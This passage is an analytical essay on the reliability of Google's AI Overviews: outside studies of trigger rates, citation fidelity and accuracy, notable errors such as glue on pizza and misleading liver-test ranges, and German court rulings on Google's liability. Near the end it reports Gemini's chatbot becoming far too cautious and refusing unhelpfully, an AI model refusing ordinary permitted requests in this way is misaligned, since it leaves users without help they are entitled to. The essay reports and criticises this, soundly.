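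The choice of test queries probably mattered more. Reid wrote that before the launch Google had evaluated overviews on samples of typical searches and on a proportion of live traffic, and had also done extensive red-teaming. Typical searches are a fair test of ordinary use, but they tend to miss rare queries, which are very numerous in total. Red-teaming should have covered some of that gap. Reid complained of "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", but a red team's job is to try such searches before the public does. The glue answer came from an ordinary question, of the sort that a sample of typical searches ought to contain.

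## Outside measurements of AI Overviews from 2024 to 2026

The first outside check on Google's repairs came from BrightEdge, which sells software for improving websites' search rankings and had tracked Google's generated answers daily since November 2023. Peters reported in *Google’s AI results are showing up less frequently, a study found* that BrightEdge found overviews on 11% of its queries on 1 June 2024 and on 7% on 30 June. Over the same month, citations of Reddit in overviews fell by 85.71% and citations of Quora by 99.69%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*.

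Both changes fit the stricter trigger rules and limits on user-generated content that Reid had announced on 30 May. In July, BrightEdge (2024) took the near-disappearance of Reddit and Quora as confirmation that Google had acted on her statement. The cuts were uneven. Overviews almost disappeared from entertainment queries and fell from 26% to 9% of ecommerce queries. But they became 12% more common on queries containing "symptoms of", so Google was evidently not just avoiding risky subjects.

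The fall in Reddit and Quora citations is better supported than its exact size. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Barely Showing Reddit Or Quora Citations Anymore* (2024), Reddit had appeared in only about 4% of overviews before the fall and Quora in almost 3%. A fall of 85.71% is six sevenths, as in a drop from 3.5% to 0.5%, so the two decimal places may come from dividing rounded numbers. Search Engine Roundtable also put Reddit's final share below 0.05%, which would be a fall of about 99%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews showing less often, with less Reddit, data shows* used data from two other tracking firms and also found that Reddit had dropped out of the ten most cited sites.

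BrightEdge did not measure whether the remaining answers were better. If overviews were as error-prone at the end of June as at the start, cutting them from 11% of queries to 7% would still have removed over a third of the errors. Citations are also an indirect measure of retrieval, because a model can read a page without citing it. BrightEdge saw overviews become somewhat more common again in July, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews volatility continues*.

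### The fall from 84% to 15%

On 4 June, BrightEdge (2024) announced a much larger drop, which got more attention. It said Google had cut AI answers from 84% of search results to under 15%. Fortune (2024) repeated the figures in an article about the glue answer, and readers could easily conclude that Google had panicked.

The 84% figure came from the opt-in experiment that preceded AI Overviews, and it included results where Google only offered to generate an answer if the user clicked. According to BrightEdge, Google began removing those offers in mid-April, a month before the public launch and even longer before anyone posted the advice about rocks and glue. 9to5Google warned that comparing 84% with 15% was inaccurate for this reason, though it still thought Google had scaled back considerably.

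Even the decline after the launch began too early to be mainly a response to the errors. BrightEdge's founder, Jim Yu, told Business Insider (*Did Google fix its AI answers?*, 2024) that the rate had dropped to about 30% by the launch and to about 11% within a week of it. Posts about AI Overviews on X took off only about a week after the launch, so only the later fall from 11% to 7% came late enough to be a response to the errors.

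BrightEdge's figures for the launch also vary widely. Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* reported a rate of 27%, and 9to5Google reported 40–50%. A year later, BrightEdge's *One Year Into Google AI Overviews* put the rate at just over 11% and called this a 22% increase since the launch, which implies a launch rate of about 9%.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that BrightEdge had probably used a narrow set of queries that did not represent Google's traffic. Another told Peters that the study seemed to mix people who had opted in to extra AI features with people who had not. Yu replied that BrightEdge tracked only people who had opted in. That answers the complaint about mixing, but Google says these users see overviews on more of their searches, so the 7% would overstate what ordinary users saw. Google's objections are reasonable, but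 it offered no figures of its own.

### Trending searches in spring 2026

The most thorough outside study is *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, wrote a program that collected the searches trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, in 19 categories, and entered each one into Google using a fresh browser with no history. The program ran 55,393 searches for 32,608 different queries, because some trended more than once.

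Overviews appeared on 13.7% of these searches. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", and 9.5% for the rest. Among queries that weren't questions, the rate was 3.4% for those with two words and 38.7% for those with six or more.

Rates also differed by subject, from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Overviews appeared on 7.5% of politics searches and 26.6% of health searches. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google exercises undisclosed editorial discretion over political topics. That is plausible, since Google says it is cautious about sensitive subjects, but sports also had a low rate, 9.8%, and few sports queries are sensitive. Another possible explanation is that many trending political searches are just a politician's name, and searches for names alone rarely trigger overviews in any category. Comparing political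 queries with others of the same length and form would separate the two explanations. The health rate shows that Google has not withheld overviews from high-stakes subjects in general, although it is based on only 278 searches.

When a query trended on several days, Google made the same decision about whether to show an overview 95.9% of the time from one appearance to the next. When it showed one both times, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of pairs and the set of links in 0.24%. Repeating a search to check a screenshot, as Reid had advised in 2024, would therefore almost never reproduce a genuine answer word for word. Outsiders can much more easily study which searches trigger an overview, because that usually stays the same when a search is repeated.

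### Why 13.7% is not a rise from 7%

BrightEdge's 7% for June 2024 and Xu and colleagues' 13.7% for spring 2026 are based on completely different queries, so the increase doesn't show that overviews doubled. BrightEdge followed keywords in industries such as healthcare, ecommerce and travel, because its customers are businesses. More than half of the searches by Xu and colleagues were about sports.

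The mix of queries alone can produce almost any rate of AI Overviews. Questions made up under 8% of the 2026 sample. If they had made up half, with the rate for each kind of query unchanged, the overall rate would have been about 37%. Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center found overviews on 98% of searches for information and on none of the searches by people ready to buy something. Measuring a rise or fall requires running the same queries, from the same kind of account, on both dates.

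### Where the citations come from

Xu and colleagues also examined the sources that overviews cite, which is relevant to Google's 2024 promise to limit user-generated content. Sites such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit supplied 14.2% of citations in overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the same results pages. Reddit supplied 0.87%. In health, the shares were 10.7% and 26.7%.

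The comparison may make Google's selection look stricter than it is. The 49.9% covers about 32 links per page, far more than the traditional ten results, so it probably includes panels of videos and social media posts. The researchers also counted all of YouTube as user-generated, although news organisations and hospitals publish there too. Other studies found a smaller gap or the opposite. *Google’s AI Overviews are cutting off the oxygen to the web* (Nolan, 2025) reported Pew Research Center data in which Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in overviews and 17% of those in standard results. A 2026 study by Nick Hagar and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that overviews relied more on user-generated content than ordinary results did.

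The same problem affects a broader finding about credibility. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 by combining published ratings from experts and the public. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.728, against 0.618 for everything on the results page. But the first ordinary result averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the overviews on the same searches. People who read only the top result may therefore get a slightly better source without the overview. The scores cover only about 60% of the overviews' citations. A different measure, which rates news sites by the links between them, showed no clear difference.

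Google has said that top web results back up what overviews show. On average, 31.5% of the sites cited in an overview were among the first five results, and 29.8% did not appear on the first page. This fits evidence from the antitrust trial that overviews draw on FastSearch. The cited sites missing from the first page had slightly higher credibility scores than those on it, and only 3.4% of the citations to them were to user-generated content, compared with 18.5% of the citations to sites on the page. Google therefore seems to choose sources for overviews by partly different criteria from those it uses to rank web results, and its limits on user-generated content could be among them.

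### Checking 98,020 claims

Reid had said that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'", because they rely on web pages. Xu and colleagues tested the link between the answers and the pages by measuring claim fidelity. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the text of every page the overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
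|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the paper's main figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so they commonly had at least one that was unsupported. Every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews, and fewer than half did in 2.7%.

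One contradicted claim was that NASA's Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a source cited for it explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The same kind of misreading produced the Obama answer in 2024. Some claims that no cited page mentions could be hallucinations even in Reid's narrow sense of made-up information, but they may also be correct information from the model's training or come from a page that it did not cite.

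Part of the 11.0% comes from the method, because the program didn't read social media or video pages and so couldn't find support there. Xu and colleagues calculated that the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3% if, in every overview that cited such a page, the page supported all the missing or contradicted claims. They call this a floor. The assumption is very generous, since a video about one claim is unlikely to support all the others.

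This figure is not quite a strict minimum, because it doesn't correct for pages that changed before the program read them. Only 48.2% of claims had support in the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, because a forecast page may show new temperatures hours after Google wrote the overview. The program also missed about a sixth of the factual claims in a check of 100 overviews, and nobody knows whether those had better or worse support. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of Grok's verdicts. Grok was too generous in the other two, so the unsupported share could be slightly too low. But only 20 of the 100 verdicts were in the "clearly supports" group, which covers most claims. The true unsupported share for these searches is probably between 5% and the low teens.

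Support was highest in health, at 94.8%, and politics, at 93.7%. The researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter standards to those subjects. The health result comes from only 74 overviews, and a later study of harder medical questions got a very different result.

### Better sources and better answers

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues say that source quality and claim fidelity are "largely independent". An earlier version of the paper gave a correlation of about 0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so source quality would account for about 0.2% of the variation in fidelity. The later version omits the correlation but keeps the conclusion.

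If the finding holds, Google can't remove the unsupported claims by choosing better websites, because fidelity depends on how the model uses a page. The Obama answer, for example, came from misreading a serious book. Better sources would help with the separate problem of the model faithfully summarizing a bad page, as it did with the advice to eat rocks.

The evidence that a site's credibility is independent of whether claims are supported is weaker than the abstract suggests. The credibility scores rate whole websites, not pages, and many citations have no score. The researchers also could not read the social media pages, which include some of the weakest sources. Most of the remaining sites were fairly credible and most claims had support, and a correlation tends to look small when neither quantity varies much. The result is therefore good evidence that support differs little among reputable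 sites, but weaker evidence about the worst sources.

Xu and colleagues make a similar claim about trigger rates, describing how often overviews appeared as largely independent of how well the cited pages supported them. Across the 19 categories, the correlation between the two was 0.313, with a p-value of 0.192. That isn't statistically significant, but with only 19 data points it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. If the true correlation were near the upper end, Google would be showing overviews much more often in the subjects where they are most reliable, which is what its trigger rule is supposed to do. The climate category makes the result harder still to interpret, because its very low fidelity score is mostly an artefact.

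### How often the answers are right

An overview can misrepresent its sources and still be true, so measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested overviews with SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions that OpenAI had compiled. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to a shortened version of the Times article in The Indian Express.

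A Google spokesperson replied that the study had "serious holes" because some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. Google also objected that the questions don't resemble what people search for. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) responds to the first objection. Google prefers a smaller, corrected version of SimpleQA, but Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. Errors in the benchmark are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 9%, though they could explain some of it.

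Google's second objection is stronger. The questions are deliberately hard, and overviews may do better on ordinary searches. This matters most for the Times article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, put the number at more than 57 million an hour. That is a tenth of Google's roughly 570 million searches an hour, so it assumes every search shows an overview. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of all searches, as they did for the trending searches, the number would be about 8 million. Both figures are estimates, because nobody outside Google knows how often overviews appear or how often they are wrong on ordinary searches.

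Sims also reported an internal Google test in which Gemini 3 gave false answers 28% of the time without Search. If that test was about as hard as Oumi's, adding Search removed roughly two thirds of the errors. This supports Google's argument that web pages make the model more reliable.

Oumi found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites. In the trending searches a few weeks later, Reddit supplied less than 1% of citations. Fewer good pages cover obscure questions, so Google may rely more on forums to answer them. The steep decline BrightEdge saw in 2024 therefore wasn't the result of a general ban, or if it was, Google later lifted the ban.

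### What the 37% and 56% mean

Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the overviews, and the result was less favourable to Gemini 3. The Decoder reported that 56% of Gemini 3's correct answers could not be verified through their links, up from 37% with Gemini 2. Sims gave the same percentages as shares of searches. Webb's breakdown of the 158 questions for which Oumi could assess overviews from both models shows what the percentages mean.

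| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews, as Sims indicated, but they count only overviews that answered the question correctly. Incorrect overviews with unsupported claims are left out. The Decoder described the figures as shares of correct answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. In Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim.

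When a correct overview contains an unsupported claim, that claim may be an extra detail, such as a date the user never asked about, rather than the main answer. Longer answers are also more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim, even if each claim is as likely to be supported as before. Webb gave a rate per claim only for Gemini 3, at 67% supported, so part of the increase could reflect longer answers.

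The increase of 19 percentage points is larger than chance would usually produce with 158 questions. If length doesn't explain it, Gemini 3 was better at finding the right answer but stuck less closely to the pages it cited. Google could also have changed retrieval in those four months, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect. Still, the result is a reason to treat accuracy and fidelity separately, since an upgrade may improve one and worsen the other.

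### Long medical questions

The worst results are for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 medical questions in September 2026, taken from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer should contain and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of the trending health searches that spring. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of query, because half of the HealthBench questions were more than about 30 words long.

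After a correction for errors by the checking software, only 56.7% of the statements with citations had support from a cited page, with a wide uncertainty range of 45.3% to 68.6%. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. About 9% of overviews cited nothing, and this was more common for questions the researchers classed as high risk.

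The three estimates of fidelity differ so much partly because the researchers checked different things.

| Study | Questions | Text checked | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all the cited pages, except social media and video | 89.0% |
| Webb (Oumi) | Hard factual questions | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Medical questions, often long | Pages cited for the statement | 56.7% |

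Oumi's test was strict, because a claim failed if its support was elsewhere on the page. Xu and colleagues were more lenient, since any cited page could support any claim. The studies also used different checking software. Agnoli and colleagues used an Oumi program that was stricter than human reviewers, so they corrected their figure. Even so, medical questions are probably harder for Google than trending ones. Support was highest for questions that needed the least clinical knowledge, though only by a few points.

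The overviews' main fault, measured against the physicians' lists, was leaving things out. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The low completeness score is partly unfair, because HealthBench's criteria are written for longer answers than overviews usually give. When physicians had listed specific wrong or potentially harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made at least one of them. The overviews did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues also cite an audit by Desheng Hu and others in which the vast majority of overviews on baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards.

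Surprisingly, how well an Overview's sources supported it had almost no correlation (0.01) with its accuracy as measured by the physicians' criteria. Overviews that cited nothing scored about the same as the others. On shorter questions, there was a very weak relationship between source support and accuracy.

If the overviews were mostly summaries of retrieved pages, as Google describes them, the well-supported ones should be at least somewhat more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini may be answering largely from what it learned in training. Or Google's system may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterward. Under the last two explanations, many errors would come from the model's weights, and the limits on satire and forum posts that Google announced in 2024 would do little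 to prevent them.

The glue answer clearly came from a retrieved page, so the same explanation might not apply to every overview or to both years. The researchers say they would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to tell the explanations apart. Outsiders can run a rough version of that test on the public Gemini models, but only Google can run it on the customised model that writes the overviews.

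## Errors in AI Overviews after the fixes

Google's May 2024 fixes targeted particular kinds of error, such as missed satire or bad advice from forums, so a later error of the same kind shows that a fix has a gap. Reports of errors can't show how large the gap is, how often overviews go wrong, or whether the fixes improved them overall, because nobody counts the searches that went well or sees the errors that Google prevented. Reports can show where a particular fix stopped working, especially when somebody rewords the query and tries again.

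### Removing answers one at a time

Google was removing individual overviews before it announced a general fix. On 24 May, The Verge (2024) reported that the company was "racing to manually disable AI Overviews for specific searches" as jokes about them spread, and that this was why so many of the answers disappeared soon after users posted them. According to Business Insider, Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth confirmed that the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews on certain queries under its content policies, and said it was using the examples to develop wider improvements.

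Six days later Reid wrote that Google does not "simply 'fix' queries one by one". The two statements are compatible if she meant that Google does more than fix individual queries, and her list of measures included removals under the content policies. But few readers of her post would have guessed that Google had first responded by removing individual answers.

Blocking individual queries is a defensible response because Google can do it in minutes, while a change to retrieval affects millions of other searches and needs testing. However, blocking one wording of a query doesn't cover other wordings.

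### Glue again

Within two weeks of the fixes, Colin McMillen, a developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", and the overview recommended glue again. 9to5Google reported that Google had by then stopped showing overviews for the queries that had originally produced the glue advice. The Verge's *Google still recommends glue for your pizza* (2024) described running McMillen's query and getting the same recommendation of an eighth of a cup. Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024) pointed out that, instead of the Reddit joke, the overview now cited news posts about the original mistake.

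Google's new limits on user-generated content and satire could not have prevented this error, because the articles were journalism. They mentioned the recipe because Google had recommended it. The model failed to distinguish a page that gives advice from one that reports somebody else's bad advice, much as it had failed with the book chapter about Obama. The one relevant fix was better detection of nonsensical queries, since there is no right amount of glue. Google's earlier block had changed when AI Overviews appeared for particular queries, but had not corrected the misreading.

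News coverage thus had opposite effects on the two famous errors. It gave Google serious pages about eating rocks, where there had been almost none, but it also gave the glue recipe new, reputable sources. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) compared this with an early internet prank in which people linked a phrase to a page until Google ranked the page first for it. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography. The comparison is loose, because the pranksters were trying to manipulate Google and the reporters were not. The problem caused by news coverage may be harder to fix, because Google can look for suspicious patterns of links but can't reasonably ask newspapers to stop quoting its mistakes.

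### Invented sayings

In April 2025, users made up idioms and found that AI Overviews would explain them. In the best-known example, which Wired reported, someone typed "You can't lick a badger twice" followed by "meaning". The overview explained that you can't trick someone a second time after tricking them once. This is a good guess that a person might well have made too, but a person would probably have mentioned never having heard the saying.

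Better detection of nonsensical queries should also have stopped AI Overviews from explaining invented idioms, although these are harder to detect than a question about eating rocks. An invented idiom is grammatical and looks like thousands of real proverbs, some so rare that few pages explain them. The model must also have generated the explanation itself, since no page about the saying existed, whereas the rocks and glue answers drew on existing web pages.

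Google told Wired that for nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and that an overview sometimes appears to provide context. In effect, this is a looser rule for when overviews appear than Google's 2023 aim of generating no answer in a data void.

### The liver test ranges

A Guardian investigation of health queries in January 2026 found the most serious of these cases. Edwards (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*, described an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, although these patients generally need to keep their weight up. Travel Tomorrow reported that searches about women's cancer tests produced "completely wrong" answers, which experts warned could lead people to ignore real symptoms.

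Google later removed answers about liver blood tests, which measure enzymes and other substances that can reveal liver damage. People who asked for the normal range got neat lists of numbers, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. The overviews didn't mention that the normal range depends on the patient's age, sex and ethnicity and on the particular test. In some cases the ranges also differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Experts feared that people with serious liver disease, which can progress without obvious symptoms, would think their results were normal and put off seeing a doctor.

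In a hypothetical case, a laboratory sets the upper limit for an enzyme at 35 for women and 50 for men, and an overview gives only the 50. A woman with a result of 45 would conclude that she was healthy. The 50 is correct and may come from a hospital's website, so the only error is that the overview omitted the limit for women.

For that reason, most of the 2024 fixes were irrelevant. The question was sensible, good pages about it exist, and the errors could have occurred without satire or forum posts as sources. Checking each number against its source would not have helped either. Only the refinements Reid had announced for health queries were meant for such cases, and they evidently did not prevent these answers.

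A Google spokesperson at first defended the overviews, saying that many of the Guardian's examples came from "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as the company could tell, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that overviews had disappeared for two queries, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found that neither search produced an overview the following Tuesday.

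The Guardian then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which at first still produced AI answers, according to TechBriefly (2026). "LFT" is the usual abbreviation for a liver function test, so these were searches for the same information. If Google had retrained the model, changed its sources or decided to show no overviews about liver tests, the results for the abbreviated queries should have changed too. The most likely explanation is that Google blocked the reported phrases, either through the trigger rule or with an output filter. Android Authority also concluded that Google had removed summaries only for specific flagged phrases, not for all health searches.

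Xu and colleagues found that Google rarely changes whether it shows an overview when a query is repeated. It is therefore unlikely that two overviews disappeared together by chance just after a newspaper complained about them.

Google would not confirm any of this. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reported that a spokesperson told the Guardian the company does not comment on individual removals in Search and focuses on making broad improvements. The reply closely resembles Reid's 2024 statement, and again both parts can be true. But it leaves unclear whether Google withdrew the answers because it agreed that the ranges were misleading or only because they were attracting bad publicity. Patients who typed the abbreviation needed the correction as much as those who typed the full phrase.

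Google did not then remove overviews from health searches in general. Agnoli and colleagues still got them for nearly all of their medical questions that September. There is a reasonable case for keeping them, because most searchers would otherwise read a web page of uncertain quality, and the overviews in that study handled emergencies well. But keeping them meant that Google relied on the answers being good enough and removed the bad ones that journalists caught.

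### The Munich publishers

German courts have examined a few overviews more closely than reporters can, because a court can make both sides produce evidence. The most detailed decision is LG München I (2026), issued on 28 May 2026 by one of Munich's regional courts (*Landgericht*, or LG). Two related publishing companies had asked the court for an injunction against Google.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", to searches for the publishers' online shop. On 20 January, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Six days later, the same search produced a different text with similar accusations, including that the business charged customers for services after phone calls that never took place. Both texts cited a law firm's warning about another company. The warning did not mention the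 publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them with that company.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers said that a search on 10 February had still produced much the same text. By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the business with the dubious company.

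Google told the court that a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text. Google seldom gives machine learning as the reason a particular answer disappeared. It may have retrained something, but the new warning addressed this one complaint so exactly that a targeted correction, or a new web page for the model to read, seems at least as likely. Apart from the unspecified "improvements to our algorithms" for misread pages, none of the measures Reid listed in 2024 was designed to address confusion between two companies.

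The judges ruled that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. They noted that the system had reworded the material, arranged it under its own headings and added advice for readers. Above all, it had made claims that the linked pages did not contain.

Google had relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's highest civil court that a search engine need act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. That rule exists because the web would be unusable without search engines, and because their operators cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can already navigate the web through the links, without overviews. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a service that is not indispensable loses the privilege. Google could also compare an overview with the pages behind it without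 contacting their authors, and it had not done so even after the complaint.

Google's lawyers also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges replied that an overview reads as a complete answer and gives no sign of being unreliable, so readers have no particular reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check its answers.

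Google argued that an injunction was unnecessary because the text no longer appeared. The judges disagreed because, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. Their conclusion rests partly on German law rather than on a technical finding. After one violation, courts presume a risk of another unless the offender signs an undertaking with a penalty attached, which Google had not done. The presumption still suits a system that words its answers differently almost every time, since deleting the text of 20 January would not have affected the text of 26 January.

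The judges granted only part of the publishers' request. They refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim is not damaging in itself and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

### True facts about somebody else

If a web page falsely calls a firm a fraud and an overview repeats this, the firm can sue the page's author, and Google can stop the error by dropping the page. Neither remedy works when an overview attaches facts about one company to another. The author of the law firm's warning had written nothing about the publishers, so they had no claim against the author. The judges noted that people in this position would have no adequate protection if Google were liable only for obvious violations. Dropping the warning from retrieval would also have hidden it from people dealing with the company it described.

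Google could have caught the Munich claims by comparing the generated answer with the linked pages, which did not contain the connection. That check was practical because it did not require retraining the model or judging the quality of any website. It would not have caught the advice to eat rocks, which did appear in the source, so that kind of error needs a different check.

The decision in LG Berlin II (2026), issued on 1 June, depended on the same distinction. A perfume company had objected to answers in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, that named the company's brands alongside "scent twins", cheaper perfumes with a similar smell. The judges rejected the claim. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), each statement in the overview had a link to a matching search result, and the judges held that Google was not using the trademarks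 to advertise anything of its own.

Lawyers disagree about whether the two decisions conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the courts took markedly different views of what a search engine does, and favors the Berlin view because liability for every generated answer could encourage Google to suppress too much. SKW Schwarz considers the decisions compatible. That is probably right on the facts, because the Munich overview invented a connection while the Berlin one stayed close to its sources, and trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests. But the courts' reasoning does conflict, because the Munich judges also relied on the overview being in Google's own words and structure, which is true of nearly every overview, including the ones in Berlin.

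In June 2026 Google said it would appeal against the Munich judgment (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and not the fundamental way in which overviews present web content. The Decoder objected that Google had not explained how it distinguished the two. According to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, the parties settled out of court before the appeal produced a decision. The judgment was provisional because it came from urgent proceedings, in which the parties need only show that their version of the facts is credible.

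The outcomes of two earlier cases, both from September 2025, depended on what the individual overview said. Frankfurt's regional court rejected an application by surgeons who objected to an overview about penis enlargement. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the overview had claimed that the operation severs a hidden part of the penis and moves it outwards. PPC Land reported that the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, but thought an incorrect overview could be unlawful in another case. In Hamburg, a company won an injunction over an overview that claimed customers had sharply criticised it. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), Google had not removed the claim when the company complained and could not show the court any sound source for it. The Hamburg judges attributed the overview directly to Google but did not make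 Google liable for every error. Google must act once somebody demonstrates that a particular statement is false.

German media regulators have since taken a similar view of authorship and now class AI search engines and chatbots as content providers, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. Their complaint against Google was about transparency and about giving its answers more prominence than links to journalism, not about errors.

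The newest of the court cases, from Aachen, involved AI Mode. In August 2026, a former chief physician at a German hospital learned that searching for his name together with a word for release from duties produced false claims about him. The answer said he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual assault and left with a six-figure payment. These events apparently concerned another former manager at the same hospital, and the linked news articles never named the doctor. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this fault entity conflation, meaning that a system merges two people or companies into one. Searches with other words, such as "termination", produced equally detailed false claims, so blocking the first query would not have protected him.

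Google reviewed his complaint and replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on the same day did not change its decision. On 24 September the Aachen court, relying on the Munich judgment, ordered Google to stop spreading the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges issued the order without first hearing Google, which could still challenge it.

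## Whether Google revised any claim about its models

Google makes claims about its models in launch posts, technical reports and model cards (short summaries of a model's uses, limits and test results). Comparing the documents from before and after the 2024 failures shows whether Google revised any of those claims.

Companies often reword such documents, so a claim counts as revised here only if Google states the earlier claim, the evidence against it and the new claim. In the cactus example, Google would have to write that it had said the model recognises jokes, that the model had mistaken one for advice, and that this may happen again on subjects with few serious pages. A statement that the model now recognises jokes better than ever would not be enough. Google has to state the old claim because a business that relied on it would otherwise have no reason to look for a new one.

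This is a strict standard to apply in hindsight, since Google published no safety case for either feature and never promised to maintain its claims in this way.

### Claims about testing

When Google launched Imagen 2 in December 2023, it wanted to do more testing before releasing it to ordinary users, according to The Decoder. Within two months, Google had added the model to its chatbot and wrote that it had "conducted extensive adversarial testing and red teaming". On its *Imagen 2* web page, Google DeepMind promised "robust safety testing" before any release. A version of the page that uses the chatbot's new name, Gemini, doesn't mention the pause, though Google may have written it in the two weeks between the renaming and the pause.

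Almost no failure could disprove claims like these, because a model's outputs are an easy check only on claims about how it behaves. Google may well have tested Imagen 2 extensively for violent and sexual pictures, and if so, its statement was still true after Gemini's pictures of popes and the Founding Fathers. Google's principles are just as hard to contradict, because a company can miss an aim without having claimed anything false. In a 2023 progress update, Google undertook to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" and conceded that fair and unfair biases are not always simple to tell apart. A year after the pause, Google (2025) summarised its work on responsible AI partly by counting more than 300 research papers, which bad pictures could not refute either.

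### Two versions of the Gemini report

Google made several such claims in its technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). In the original version, from December 2023, Google explained how it had made the models' written answers safer. Its staff listed about 20 types of harm, collected queries likely to provoke each one, and trained the models on better answers. To produce those answers in bulk, they gave a language model variants of Google's content policy and had it revise and choose between drafts. Google's policies for the models covered fairness and inclusion, among other areas.

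This resembles Mike Solana's account of the image tool, in which a language model also turned a written policy into training examples. The report is about text, so it doesn't confirm that Google did the same with image requests. But it shows that Google was using the method before the image feature launched, which makes Solana's account more credible.

Google claimed that in Gemini Pro, its mid-sized model, this training had dealt with most of the harms it had identified "without any perceptible decrease on response helpfulness". Two months later, Raghavan wrote that the model in the app had become far too cautious. If the app's model had similar training, his admission is evidence against the claim.

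In a later version of the report, which already uses the chatbot's new name, Google described the same training without repeating that claim. It called the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness "a critical challenge" and noted that a refusal may be harmless but does not help the user. In these documents, this is the closest Google comes to withdrawing a claim about over-refusal. It does not count as a withdrawal, because Google did not mention the old wording or explain why it dropped it. Google could also have made the change before the pause, in which case the uproar did not prompt it.

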